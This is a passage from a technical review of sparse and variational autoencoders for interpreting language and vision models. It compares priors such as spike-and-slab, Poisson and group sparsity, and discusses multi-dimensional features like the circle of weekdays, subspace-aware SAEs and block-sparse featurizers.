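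The comparison covers only one setting for each model, and the researchers deliberately did not test whether the latents were interpretable. A low error with few active latents does not show that VAEase found the language model's features. VAEase also departs from the usual probability model because its decoder uses the encoder's noise levels for the same activation it is reconstructing, so the loss is no longer a strict lower bound on the evidence.

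### How far the negative result reaches

Baker and Li's experiments are strong evidence against combining an isotropic Gaussian prior with independent noise added before a hard selection of latents. The L2 equivalence is exact and holds for any language model when σ is fixed at 1 and the code doesn't sample. The noise results are less general because they come from a one-layer model. Larger models may have stronger features relative to the noise, and a smaller K may leave a wider gap at the cutoff.

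The experiments did not include structured priors. Without sampling, such a prior would replace ½‖μ‖² with ½μᵀΛμ, which can favor particular combinations of latents. It could therefore affect the dictionary even though the isotropic prior did little. We can't infer its effect from the 13 seeds of the isotropic model.

A structured prior is less promising with sampling. Even without the KL term, when training only had to reduce the reconstruction error, the V-SAE explained just 35.1% of the variance. Adding a KL term with a different covariance can't improve on the best reconstruction possible without one. It could help only by leading training to a better solution, so a structured prior would probably need a different way of adding noise to be useful.

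One untested option is to make the selection of which latents are active part of the probability model. The encoder would output the probability that each latent is on and its strength if it is on. The model could then represent uncertainty about whether a text mentions Paris separately from uncertainty about how strongly the Paris latent should fire. Baker and Li's V-SAE uses the same Gaussian noise for both.

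## Which priors produce codes with exact zeros?

A sampled code can contain exact zeros only if its distribution gives zero a positive probability. Gaussian and Laplace distributions are continuous, so the probability of drawing exactly zero is 0. The Laplace density has a sharp peak at zero, but with τ = 1 only about 1% of draws land within 0.01 of it. An ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty gets zeros because it computes the most probable code instead of sampling one, so a V-SAE that samples needs another source of zeros.

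### Spike-and-slab priors

A spike-and-slab prior first decides whether a latent is on, and then how strong it is:

p(z) = (1 − α) δ(z) + α N(z; 0, 1)

A spike-and-slab prior combines a spike δ(z), which puts all its probability at exactly zero, with a Gaussian slab, and α is the probability that the latent is on. This lets a researcher model a feature as rare without also assuming that it is weak. Mitchell and Beauchamp introduced the prior in statistics in 1988, as *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) notes.

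The encoder needs the same form. For each activation it outputs a probability γ that the latent is on, and a mean μ and noise level σ for its strength if it is. Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2019), in *Variational Sparse Coding*, derived the KL between any two such distributions. With the prior above, it is the sum of an on/off part and a size part:

on/off part = γ log(γ/α) + (1 − γ) log[(1 − γ)/(1 − α)]

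size part = γ × ½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The size part is the familiar Gaussian penalty, but it applies only to the extent that the latent is on. With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the penalties in nats are:

| Encoder's output for one latent | On/off part | Size part | Total | Under N(0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly off | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Certainly on, mean 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
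| Certainly on, mean 2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| On with probability 0.5, mean 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 | no equivalent |

For a code with 2,048 latents, of which 20 are on with mean 1, the total penalty is about 159 nats, compared with 3,712 under the isotropic prior. Nearly all of the penalty under the isotropic prior comes from the latents that are off.

A spike-and-slab prior produces exact zeros only with a matching encoder. If the encoder outputs an ordinary Gaussian, γ is 1 for every latent and every activation, and the on/off part of the KL divergence is always −log α. Because this is a constant, the model trains exactly as if the prior were N(0, I). If Baker and Li's early trials used a Gaussian encoder, this would explain why a spike-and-slab prior did no better there than a Gaussian one. Some researchers replace the spike with a very narrow Gaussian, which does affect a Gaussian encoder,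 but the latents then end up near zero rather than exactly zero.

Spike-and-slab models are also harder to fit. *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) points out that the true posterior has several peaks, whereas under a Laplace prior it has only one. Suppose either of two latents could explain an activation, but not both together. An encoder that treats them as independent can at best turn each on half the time, so a quarter of its samples contain both latents and a quarter contain neither.

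Gradients are also a problem, because a small change in γ usually leaves a sampled on/off value unchanged. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) still lists this difficulty, along with the choice of α, for a spike-and-slab model. That model reconstructs signals from indirect measurements and is not applied to language models.

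### Variational sparse coding

Tonolini and colleagues built a VAE around the spike-and-slab distribution, with a smooth approximation to the on/off switch so that gradients can pass through it. Their prior is more flexible than the one above. The model learns a set of artificial inputs, and a classifier picks one of them for each real input. The encoder's output for that artificial input serves as the prior, and an extra penalty keeps the prior's average on-probability close to α. This design assumes that inputs fall into kinds, and that inputs of the same kind use roughly the same latents.

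Even with this prior, when α was very low, the model could store almost everything in a fixed set of latents and leave the rest off for nearly every input. The researchers therefore started training with every slab fixed at N(0, 1). The strengths then carried no information, so the encoder had to distinguish inputs by *which* latents were on. The researchers then gradually removed this constraint.

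The spike-and-slab model was tested on drawings of smiling faces in which the mouth, eyes, hat and bow tie each appeared half the time. Three to six continuous variables controlled each part, for a total of 18. A β-VAE with exactly 18 latents recovered the variables fairly well, but one with 60 spread them over too many latents. The spike-and-slab model, also given 60, used 20 and assigned mostly separate groups of latents to the four parts.

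This is good evidence that the model can find the right groups, but the correlations were less clean within a group. The prior was also deliberately set too low. α was 1%, although on average 9 of the 18 variables are present, which is 15% of the 60 latents. So α acted as a tunable penalty, not as an estimate of how often features occur.

The decoder was a nonlinear network, so the result may not carry over to a V-SAE. But the active latents did reflect image content on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. T-shirts shared most of their active latents with shirts but not with trousers.

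### Thresholding the samples

Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, avoid the on/off switch. They draw s from a Laplace distribution with scale b, set it to zero if it lies within a threshold λ of zero, and otherwise move it towards zero by λ. The probability that a latent survives is

P(on) = exp(−λ/b)

With a Laplace scale of b = 1, a threshold of 2.3 leaves 10% of latents nonzero. The tail of a Laplace distribution has the same shape wherever we cut it, so the surviving values again follow a Laplace distribution. The result is exactly a spike-and-slab distribution with a Laplace slab.

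For the encoder, the threshold is centered on the mean μ instead of zero, and the same formula, which doesn't contain μ, gives the probability that the latent is on. With a fixed threshold λ, a latent therefore has to be noisy to be on reliably. Being on 90% of the time, for example, requires a noise scale b of about 9.5λ. An ordinary spike-and-slab encoder can set the probability and the noise scale separately. Fallah and Rozell also tried learning λ for each input, which removes this constraint but tended to activate more latents.

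Two shortcuts make training work. The KL term uses the distributions before thresholding, and the gradient is computed as if the threshold weren't there. With the true gradient, the encoder's parameters shrank until training became unstable or the posterior collapsed.

Fallah and Rozell compared several priors on 16 × 16 patches of natural images, with a linear decoder and 256 dictionary columns. The reference was FISTA, which searches for the best L1 code for each patch. The loss below is the sum of squared error, an L1 penalty and a penalty on large dictionaries. They drew 20 codes per patch and trained on the best one.

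| Method | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| FISTA search | 101 |
| Gaussian | 1,350 |
| Laplace | 579 |
| Spike-and-slab | 239 |
| Gaussian with threshold | 230 |
| Laplace with threshold | 194 |

Adding a threshold to the Gaussian reduced the loss far more than replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, but this loss favors sparse codes by design. On a different loss, which measures how well each method fits the patches as a probability model, the spike-and-slab (0.21) and plain Gaussian (0.22) methods did much better than the thresholded Laplace (1.13). A model can evidently assign high probability to the data without a sparse code.

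### Heavy tails and spike counts

Neuroscientists have also worked on variational sparse coding, usually with a linear decoder like a V-SAE's. In *Sparse-Coding Variational Auto-Encoders*, Barello, Charles and Pillow combined a deep encoder with a linear decoder, more latents than pixels and a heavy-tailed prior. They reported better test performance on natural images than earlier ways of fitting the same sparse coding model. Geadah, Barello and colleagues (2024) published a revised version under the same title. Under the heavy-tailed prior, strong activity is rare but not extremely rare, and a sampled latent is never exactly zero.

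A heavy-tailed prior doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) found that, with the same prior, fixing the length of each dictionary column at 1 greatly increased the number of columns the model learned to use. Without this constraint, training can shrink a noisy latent's column to zero, which removes the latent along with its noise.

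Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, replaced continuous latents with counts, like the number of times a neuron fires in a short interval. Each latent follows a Poisson distribution, which produces 0, 1, 2 and so on. The prior has a learned average rate r for each latent and gives an exact zero with probability exp(−r), or 95% when r = 0.05. The encoder outputs a factor d that multiplies this rate, and the KL term is

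KL = r (1 − d + d log d)

With a prior rate of r = 0.05, a latent adds 0.05 nats to the KL penalty when its rate is 0, 2.0 when its rate is 1, and 9.3 when its rate is 3. A low prior rate therefore penalizes strong activity heavily.

Sampling noise adds a second penalty. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so if m is the vector of rates for an activation, the expected squared error with a linear decoder is

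‖x − Wm‖² + Σ mᵢ‖wᵢ‖²

When the columns have length 1, the last term is exactly an L1 penalty on the rates. This penalty would remain even without a KL term, so the noise itself pushes the code towards sparsity. Gaussian noise doesn't have this effect, because the encoder can choose the size of the noise independently of the mean.

The drawback of a Poisson latent is that it can't be both weak and reliable. At a rate of 1 it is zero in 37% of draws, and at a rate of 3 in 5%. The rate alone sets the latent's presence, strength and precision, whereas a spike-and-slab encoder sets them separately.

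On natural image patches, with 512 latents for 256 pixels, about 2% of the Poisson latents were dead, compared with about 80% of Gaussian or Laplace latents. Vafaii and colleagues also measured each latent's selectivity, from 0 if it responded equally to every image to 1 if it responded to only one. The Poisson VAE scored 0.94, similar to two classic sparse coding algorithms, LCA (0.91) and ISTA (0.96).

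But LCA reconstructed the patches far better. To find out why, the researchers kept the dictionary that the Poisson VAE had learned and used LCA to find the codes. This nearly closed the gap, so the dictionary was good and the encoder was the weak part. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) repeats this explanation. The encoder-free model that Vafaii, Rao and colleagues later tested on Gemma 2 2B avoids the problem by using search to find every code.

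### Putting the assumption after the noise

Miao and colleagues argue that changing the prior of a VAE is a surprisingly ineffective way to give its codes a desired structure, partly because the prior competes with reconstruction and partly because of the shape of the encoder's noise. Under a sparse prior in two dimensions, most codes lie on or near one of the axes, so the noise around each code should be wide along that axis and narrow across it. A standard Gaussian encoder would have to learn to change the shape of its noise depending on where the code lies. In their two-dimensional test, it failed to match the sparse prior, both for individual inputs and for the pooled codes.

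Their alternative, InteL-VAE, keeps the Gaussian noise and the prior N(0, I) on an intermediate vector y and computes the code as z = g(y). The noise goes through the same function as the prior, so it automatically takes on the right shape. Miao and colleagues prove that

KL for z ≤ KL for y

because applying the same function to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart. The two sides are equal if g is invertible.

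For example, let g be a ReLU. The prior then puts probability 0.5 on z being exactly zero. If the encoder gives y a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, z is almost certainly zero. The KL is 1.25 nats for y but 0.69 nats for z. The model gets exact zeros from a Gaussian prior, but training uses the larger KL, so the penalty is higher than necessary.

To make the codes sparse, Miao and colleagues multiply y by the output of a small selector network, which gives each latent a factor between 0 and 1. They also add a penalty that encourages the selector to use few latents for each input, but different ones for different inputs. They tested the model on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to real ones, and a higher sparsity score means a sparser code.

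| Model | FID | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 68.6 | 0.22 |
| Tonolini and colleagues' model, two settings | 328 and 337 | 0.25 and 0.28 |
| InteL-VAE, weaker penalty | 64.9 | 0.25 |
| InteL-VAE, stronger penalty | 68.0 | 0.46 |

InteL-VAE doubled the sparsity without making the images worse. But the extra penalty rewards sparsity directly, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalty and how much from placing the selector after the noise.

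Placing a sparse step after the noise isn't enough. Baker and Li's V-SAE also does this, using TopK as the function g, and the noise ruined its selection of latents. One difference is that Miao and colleagues use only continuous functions, so that gradients can pass through them. A small amount of noise in y then causes only a small change in z, whereas with TopK it can switch one latent off and another on.

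### Fixed and adaptive sparsity

An ordinary VAE tends to leave the same latents unused for every input, because a linear decoder can block their noise only by shrinking their dictionary columns to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* calls this fixed sparsity, in contrast to the adaptive sparsity of an SAE, whose active latents change from input to input.

With VAEase's gate, which multiplies each sampled latent by 1 − σ, the noise that reaches the decoder has variance σ²(1 − σ)²:

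| σ | Noise variance, ordinary VAE | Noise variance, VAEase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The noise is low at both ends, so a latent can be off for one token and on for the next while its column stays the same. The gate adds no parameters.

Two simpler ideas would not work, according to the paper. If the decoder received σ as a separate input, the encoder could store the whole activation in σ and leave z unused. If the decoder first passed the code through a flexible network, such as an attention layer, that network's output wouldn't need to be sparse, because the KL term applies only to z.

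#### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem concerns data that lie on several separate surfaces, or manifolds, such as a set of planes through a higher-dimensional space. It assumes that:

- each manifold can be smoothly flattened into a space of its own dimension, and contains a positive share of the data that isn't concentrated on a lower-dimensional part of it
- small changes in the input of the encoder or decoder cause only proportionately small changes in its mean output
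- the code has at least as many latents as the dimensions of all the manifolds added together
- the decoder's noise variance goes to zero

Under these conditions, the best possible VAEase model has a reconstruction error that goes to zero. For almost every data point, the number of active latents equals the dimension of the manifold the point lies on. The paper also proves that an ordinary VAE can't do this on some data sets.

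The third condition is a serious limitation for language models. In superposition, every combination of features spans its own subspace. With 100 features and 5 active at a time, there are about 75 million combinations, and the theorem would require 376 million latents. An ideal SAE would need only 100, because it reuses the same latent in many combinations. VAEase may also be able to reuse latents, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

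The theorem also covers only the number of latents, not what they represent. On a four-dimensional subspace, it holds whether the four latents separate the true features or mix them.

A second theorem shows that the VAEase loss for one data point has a single minimum if the decoder's directions are perpendicular and already known, and only their scales are left to learn. The loss of a comparable SAE can have 2ᵈ local minima in d dimensions, or 1,024 in ten. This suggests that noise can smooth away bad local minima, but the theorem assumes the directions are known, and finding them is an SAE's main task.

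#### Results

The synthetic tests used three 4-dimensional linear subspaces and four curved manifolds. The table shows how many latents each model used on each of them:

| | True dimensions | VAEase | Ordinary VAE | TopK SAE | SAE with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspaces | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 4 | 13, 13, 13 | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 11, 8 |
| Curved manifolds | 5, 5, 10, 10 | 5, 5, 11, 11 | 17, 21, 20, 19 | 10, 12, 18, 19 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

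VAEase was almost exactly right. On the linear data, the ordinary VAE used 13 latents everywhere, close to the three subspaces' combined 12 dimensions, as the theory predicts. With K = 4, no TopK code had more than 4 active latents, but different points on the same subspace used different latents. This counts as an error in the test, although it would be correct if the subspace contained sparse features.

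On real data, each cell shows the reconstruction error followed by the average number of active latents:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 10.1 / 16.0 | 8.11 / 15.0 | 0.217 / 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 9.81 / 18.0 | 8.42 / 18.1 | 0.277 / 90.0 |
| VAEase | 9.71 / 16.2 | 8.39 / 12.4 | 0.187 / 16.7 |

The embeddings are vectors that a language model produced from Yelp reviews. The advantage was large there, as it was on the Pythia activations.

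On the images, VAEase's set of active latents changed less than the term "adaptive" suggests. For two MNIST images of different digits, an average of only 0.49 latents were active for one image but not the other, compared with 0.31 for the same digit. On Fashion-MNIST, the averages were 2.11 for different types of clothing and 0.68 for the same type. VAEase therefore used nearly the same latents for every MNIST image, which may explain why it did only slightly better than the ordinary VAE.

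The language-model test also used a much smaller dictionary than a typical SAE experiment, with 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations. The test on embeddings used 512 latents for 768 dimensions. Both dictionaries had fewer columns than dimensions, so we don't know whether VAEase keeps its advantage when the columns have to overlap.

### Where do the zeros come from?

These experiments suggest that a code's sparsity seldom comes from its prior. Three comparisons kept a Gaussian prior and changed only what happens between the sample and the decoder. Fallah and Rozell's threshold cut the loss from 1,350 to 230. Vafaii and colleagues added a ReLU to a Gaussian VAE, which raised its selectivity from 0.37 to 0.69. VAEase's gate cut the average number of active latents on Pythia by about three quarters. Changing only the prior did much less. A Laplace prior left about as many latents dead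 as a Gaussian one in Vafaii and colleagues' test, and a spike in the prior has no effect on a Gaussian encoder.

Thresholds, ReLU and Poisson counts produce exact zeros, and so does spike-and-slab sampling if its switch is strictly on or off. VAEase produces an exact zero only when σ is exactly 1. In practice σ only comes close to 1, so the VAEase paper uses a cutoff to separate active from inactive latents.

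Once the encoder or gate can produce zeros, the prior determines the penalty for an active latent. The spike-and-slab and Poisson priors can set this penalty separately for each latent through α or r, so they can model some features as rarer than others. N(0, I) has no such per-latent setting, and in VAEase the penalty depends on how precise an active latent has to be.

Most of these priors also treat latents as independent, so they solve the problem of zeros without describing how features vary together. The exception is Tonolini and colleagues' prior, in which each learned artificial input comes with its own pattern of likely latents. A researcher could go further and put the dependence in the switches. Suppose the "mentions Paris" latent is on for 20% of tokens where "French text" is on, and for 0.5% of other tokens. The on/off penalties for Paris would then be:

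| | Paris off | Paris on |
|---|---|---|
| French text on | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| French text off | 0.005 | 5.3 |

This prior gives the Paris feature a smaller penalty for being on in French text, but the feature is still more likely to be off than on, so the prior doesn't push its value up as a Gaussian correlation would. Dependent switches can also represent one-sided relationships, which a Gaussian correlation can't.

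## Can a prior describe features that are planes or curves?

Some features may need more than one number. Suppose a language model represents the day of the week as a point on a circle. If Monday is at angle t = 0 and each later day is a seventh of a turn further on, two latents can hold the day as

(z₁, z₂) = (cos t, sin t)

When all seven days are equally common, both latents have mean 0 and variance ½, and their covariance is 0. But they are far from independent, because z₁² + z₂² = 1. If z₁ is 0.62, for example, z₂ must be 0.78 (Tuesday) or −0.78 (Sunday).

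A covariance matrix cannot express this dependence. Under a Gaussian prior with the same means and covariance, the latents are independent, and the most probable point is the center of the circle, where there are no days. Only about 15% of draws from this prior land within 0.1 of the circle.

### Latents that switch on together

A block-diagonal Gaussian prior assumes that the latents in a block rise and fall together. The two weekday latents are both zero when a token has nothing to do with days, and otherwise they can take any values on the circle. Group sparsity assumes this looser relationship, in which the latents in a block switch on together but can take any values.

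The usual penalty, called the group lasso, is

λ Σ ‖z_g‖

where z_g is the part of the code in block g and ‖z_g‖ is its length, or L2 norm. Because the length isn't squared, the penalty can set whole blocks to exactly zero. It also depends only on the length, so it treats all points on a circle alike:

| Code | Gaussian, correlation 0.8 | L1 | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
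| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.28 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 2.50 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The correlated Gaussian penalizes the third point nine times as much as the second, and L1 favors points that lie on an axis. Group-sparse models usually drop the ReLU as well, because two latents that can't be negative cover only a quarter of the circle.

The corresponding prior treats the blocks as independent, each with a density proportional to exp(−‖z_g‖/τ). This is the Laplace prior applied to the length of each block, and λ is again 2s²/τ. If the block's dictionary columns are perpendicular and have length 1, the most probable code is shorter than the true one by λ/2 but points in the same direction, so shrinkage weakens the weekday feature without changing which day it represents.

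Another version counts active blocks. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive it from a spike-and-slab prior that switches each block on with probability α and then draws its values uniformly from a ball of radius R. With V as the volume of that ball, the most probable code minimizes the squared error plus, for each active block,

2s² log[(1 − α)V / α]

With α = 0.01 and R = 10, the logarithm is 7.6 for a block of one latent, 10.3 for two and 12.9 for three, so a larger block has to reduce the error by more to be worth using. But the derivation compares a probability at zero with a density everywhere else, so the result depends on the units. With R = 0.1 and three latents, the logarithm is −0.9, and the penalty would become a reward for using a block. The derivation justifies counting blocks but doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

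A V-SAE could avoid this problem by giving each block a single on/off switch. At α = 0.01, the KL term would then add 4.6 nats for switching on a block of any size, whereas with independent spike-and-slab latents it would add 4.6 nats for each latent switched on. The group-sparse models below have no KL term and don't sample their codes, so they test group sparsity but not this variational form of it.

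### Do language models have such features?

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds an example of the second. A feature that can't be split this way, such as a circle, is irreducible and counts as truly multi-dimensional.

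By this definition, every Gaussian is reducible, because rotating it to its principal axes makes the coordinates independent. Whatever its covariance, a Gaussian prior on a block therefore describes the block as a set of separate one-dimensional features.

To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues clustered the dictionary columns of SAEs by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the 20th century. Out of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. The radius of each circle varied with the strength of the feature, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

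The models use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 correctly and Llama completed 29. The researchers then moved the day's representation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. But they found few other interpretable examples, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

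*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* adds examples from Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, age and color, and calls such curved, low-dimensional shapes concept manifolds. Moving activations between the average positions of neighboring values changed the model's outputs smoothly.

However, a circle of seven points need not be a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle also represents the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found that it was at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighboring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while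 an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for uncertainty between two days, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the uncertainty grew, activations moved towards the center, staying close to one day's direction instead of moving around the circle. In web text, the activations formed seven clusters once they removed the shift that context caused for all days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

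This weakens the most familiar argument for group sparsity. If the days of the week are seven states, each a direction with a varying strength, an ordinary SAE with one latent per day describes them well and needs only one active latent per token. It mainly misses the order of the days. Temperature or age could be stronger examples because their values are continuous, but Gupta and colleagues did not test them.

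### How ordinary SAEs cover a curve

An ordinary SAE can follow a circle by assigning different latents to different stretches of it, which researchers call tiling. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and only one latent may be active. With N evenly spaced decoder columns, the largest error is sin(π/N), so keeping it below 0.1 takes 32 columns and below 0.01 takes 315. Two latents that can be active together and take either sign reproduce the circle exactly.

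Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalize this argument. For a feature of size t that fills d dimensions, if at most k latents may be active for it and k is less than d, the number of columns needed to keep the error below ε is at least

C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. Making the error ten times smaller therefore increases this lower bound as follows:

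| Dimensions of the feature | Latents active for it | Increase in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1 | 100 times |
| 6 | 1 | 100,000 times |
| 6 | 2 | 100 times |
| 6 | 3 | 10 times |

With six active latents, six columns are enough for any precision.

The bound applies only if the feature's values fill a patch of the sphere in its d dimensions. A continuous circle does this in two dimensions, but seven points don't. Neither does a thin curve winding through six dimensions, which takes far fewer columns to cover than the bound suggests. Also, k counts only the latents available for this one feature, and an SAE with 64 active latents might well be able to use two of them for the day of the week.

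Dalili and Mahdavi's second argument holds without a limit on the number of active latents. They show that even when the dictionary already has a perpendicular basis for the feature, adding any other direction in the same subspace lowers the average L1 loss, provided the penalty isn't too strong. For example, in the table of penalties, a point at 45° has an L1 penalty of 1.41 with two latents on the axes, but 1 with a single latent pointing at it. L1 therefore favors tiling even when the SAE could represent the plane with its existing latents. The proof does not cover TopK.

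Trained SAEs fall between tiling and a compact description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examined five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The number of latents needed to reconstruct a manifold well was much larger than the dimension of the flat subspace containing it, and the latents' ranges overlapped. For example, some latents for calendar years responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so fired for one year in every ten. The paper calls this mixture "dilution".

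### Subspace-aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative divides the latents into groups and applies a TopK rule to the groups, keeping the s groups with the largest lengths. Latents in those groups keep their values, including negative ones. The method also penalizes the singular values of each group's combined encoder and decoder, which measure how strongly the group uses each dimension. This discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs.

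They prove that this objective can recover a feature's subspace, under the following conditions:

- only one feature is present, without noise, and its values are spread evenly over a full sphere of radius t in d dimensions
- each group has at least d latents, and only one group may be active
- the penalty on dimensions is positive but below t²/d, which is 0.5 for a circle of radius 1

Every solution with the lowest possible loss then uses a single group for almost all values of the feature, and that group spans exactly the right subspace. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches such a solution, or that the model can select the right groups when several features overlap. The proof also assumes that every sizeable part of the feature varies in all d dimensions, so it doesn't cover a feature with only discrete values, such as the seven days of the week.

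In experiments on GPT-2, the model had 4,096 groups of 6 latents, with 20 groups active. The ordinary SAEs had the same number of dictionary columns and active latents. The table gives the best ordinary SAE on each measure:

| | Best ordinary SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
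| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The concept families included weekdays, months, countries and colors. A simple classifier tried to identify the member, such as which month a text mentioned, using either one group of six latents or up to six ordinary latents. The limit is the same for both, but it favors a shared subspace because two coordinates on a circle can distinguish all twelve months, while six latents that each respond to one month can't.

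The groups reconstructed activations slightly less well, and their activity was harder to describe in words. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's space. That could be one broad feature for time or several features sharing a group. The subspace-aware model was also trained with normalized inputs and a gradual increase in learning rate, which the ordinary SAEs lacked, so some of the improvement may not come from the groups.

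Interventions on Mistral 7B suggest that the groups affect the model's predictions. Removing the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9% on one set of prompts. On other prompts, adding a vector from the month group raised this probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while it reached at most 8.3% with a weekday or random vector.

### Block-Sparse Featurizers

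Fel and colleagues proposed a similar family of models for vision, called Block-Sparse Featurizers. The simplest version computes all latents with a linear encoder and keeps the blocks with the largest norms. The Grassmannian version also makes the columns within each block perpendicular and uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding. A third version selects blocks with the group lasso.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first tested the models on sums of known shapes, such as circles, spheres and tori. A single block explained 93% to 97% of a shape's variance. An ordinary SAE explained 53% when it could use as many of its best latents as a block contained.

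No ground truth exists for a real model, so the researchers compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to record which blocks are active, their values, the remaining error and the dictionary. Blocks save bits because one label covers several latents. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while naming 24 active latents out of 12,288 takes about 247.

On the image model DINOv3, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four latents. The simplest version did best with blocks of one to three, so single directions sometimes did as well as any larger block. Blocks of 16 latents still used only about three dimensions on average, by a measure that gives less weight to weak directions.

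Individual blocks also described some known features more clearly. The older image model InceptionV1 has neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, and an ordinary SAE also splits the angles among its latents. But a single block responded to curves at every angle. As a curve turned through 360°, 59% of the variation in the block's output completed one cycle, 18% completed two and 12% completed three. An artificial input containing only the one-cycle pattern plus noise produced almost none of the other two patterns, so those came from InceptionV1 and not from the block.

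In DINOv3, the strength of one block followed the brightness of rendered scenes as the sun moved, regardless of which object they showed. Other researchers have since extended the method. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to models that control robots, and *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses information about objects in images to guide what each group learns.

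#### A test with 128 known features

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian version on 64 straight and 64 curved features in 128 dimensions. Each of the 300,000 data points was the sum of four features. The model had 256 blocks of three latents and kept four blocks active, which matched the data almost perfectly. For each feature, they found the block that fired with it most consistently and measured how much of the feature's variance that block explained, where 1 is perfect:

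| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents regrouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-Sparse Featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The first row is a weak baseline, because a single latent can't reconstruct a curve however good the SAE is. The regrouped latents are a fairer comparison, with best scores of 0.65 and 0.59. Both regrouping methods use statistics on which latents fire together, so they can group two correlated features as one, but the correlations didn't affect the blocks.

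Even in these favorable conditions, some features split between two blocks, usually along nearly perpendicular directions. Which features split depended on the random seed, and in at least one of ten runs each feature had a single block. Having as many blocks as features didn't help, and with eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split.

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete. On the correlated data, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. They also trained the original model on DINOv3 and another image model, CLIP, where most of the features they examined were split among several blocks.

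### Reading ordinary latents together

An SAE that tiles a curve may still capture it. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that lines can represent curves if researchers interpret latents in groups. For example, one latent responds to cold weather, another to extreme heat, and together with others they cover the whole range of temperatures.

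Engels and colleagues' results support this, because they found their circles with ordinary SAEs. They also used the plane from their SAE clusters to change the weekday in Mistral 7B. At the layer where they had trained the SAE, this worked slightly less well than using the plane of a circle fitted directly to the activations. When they applied both planes two layers earlier, the SAE plane still worked, but the fitted plane had almost no effect.

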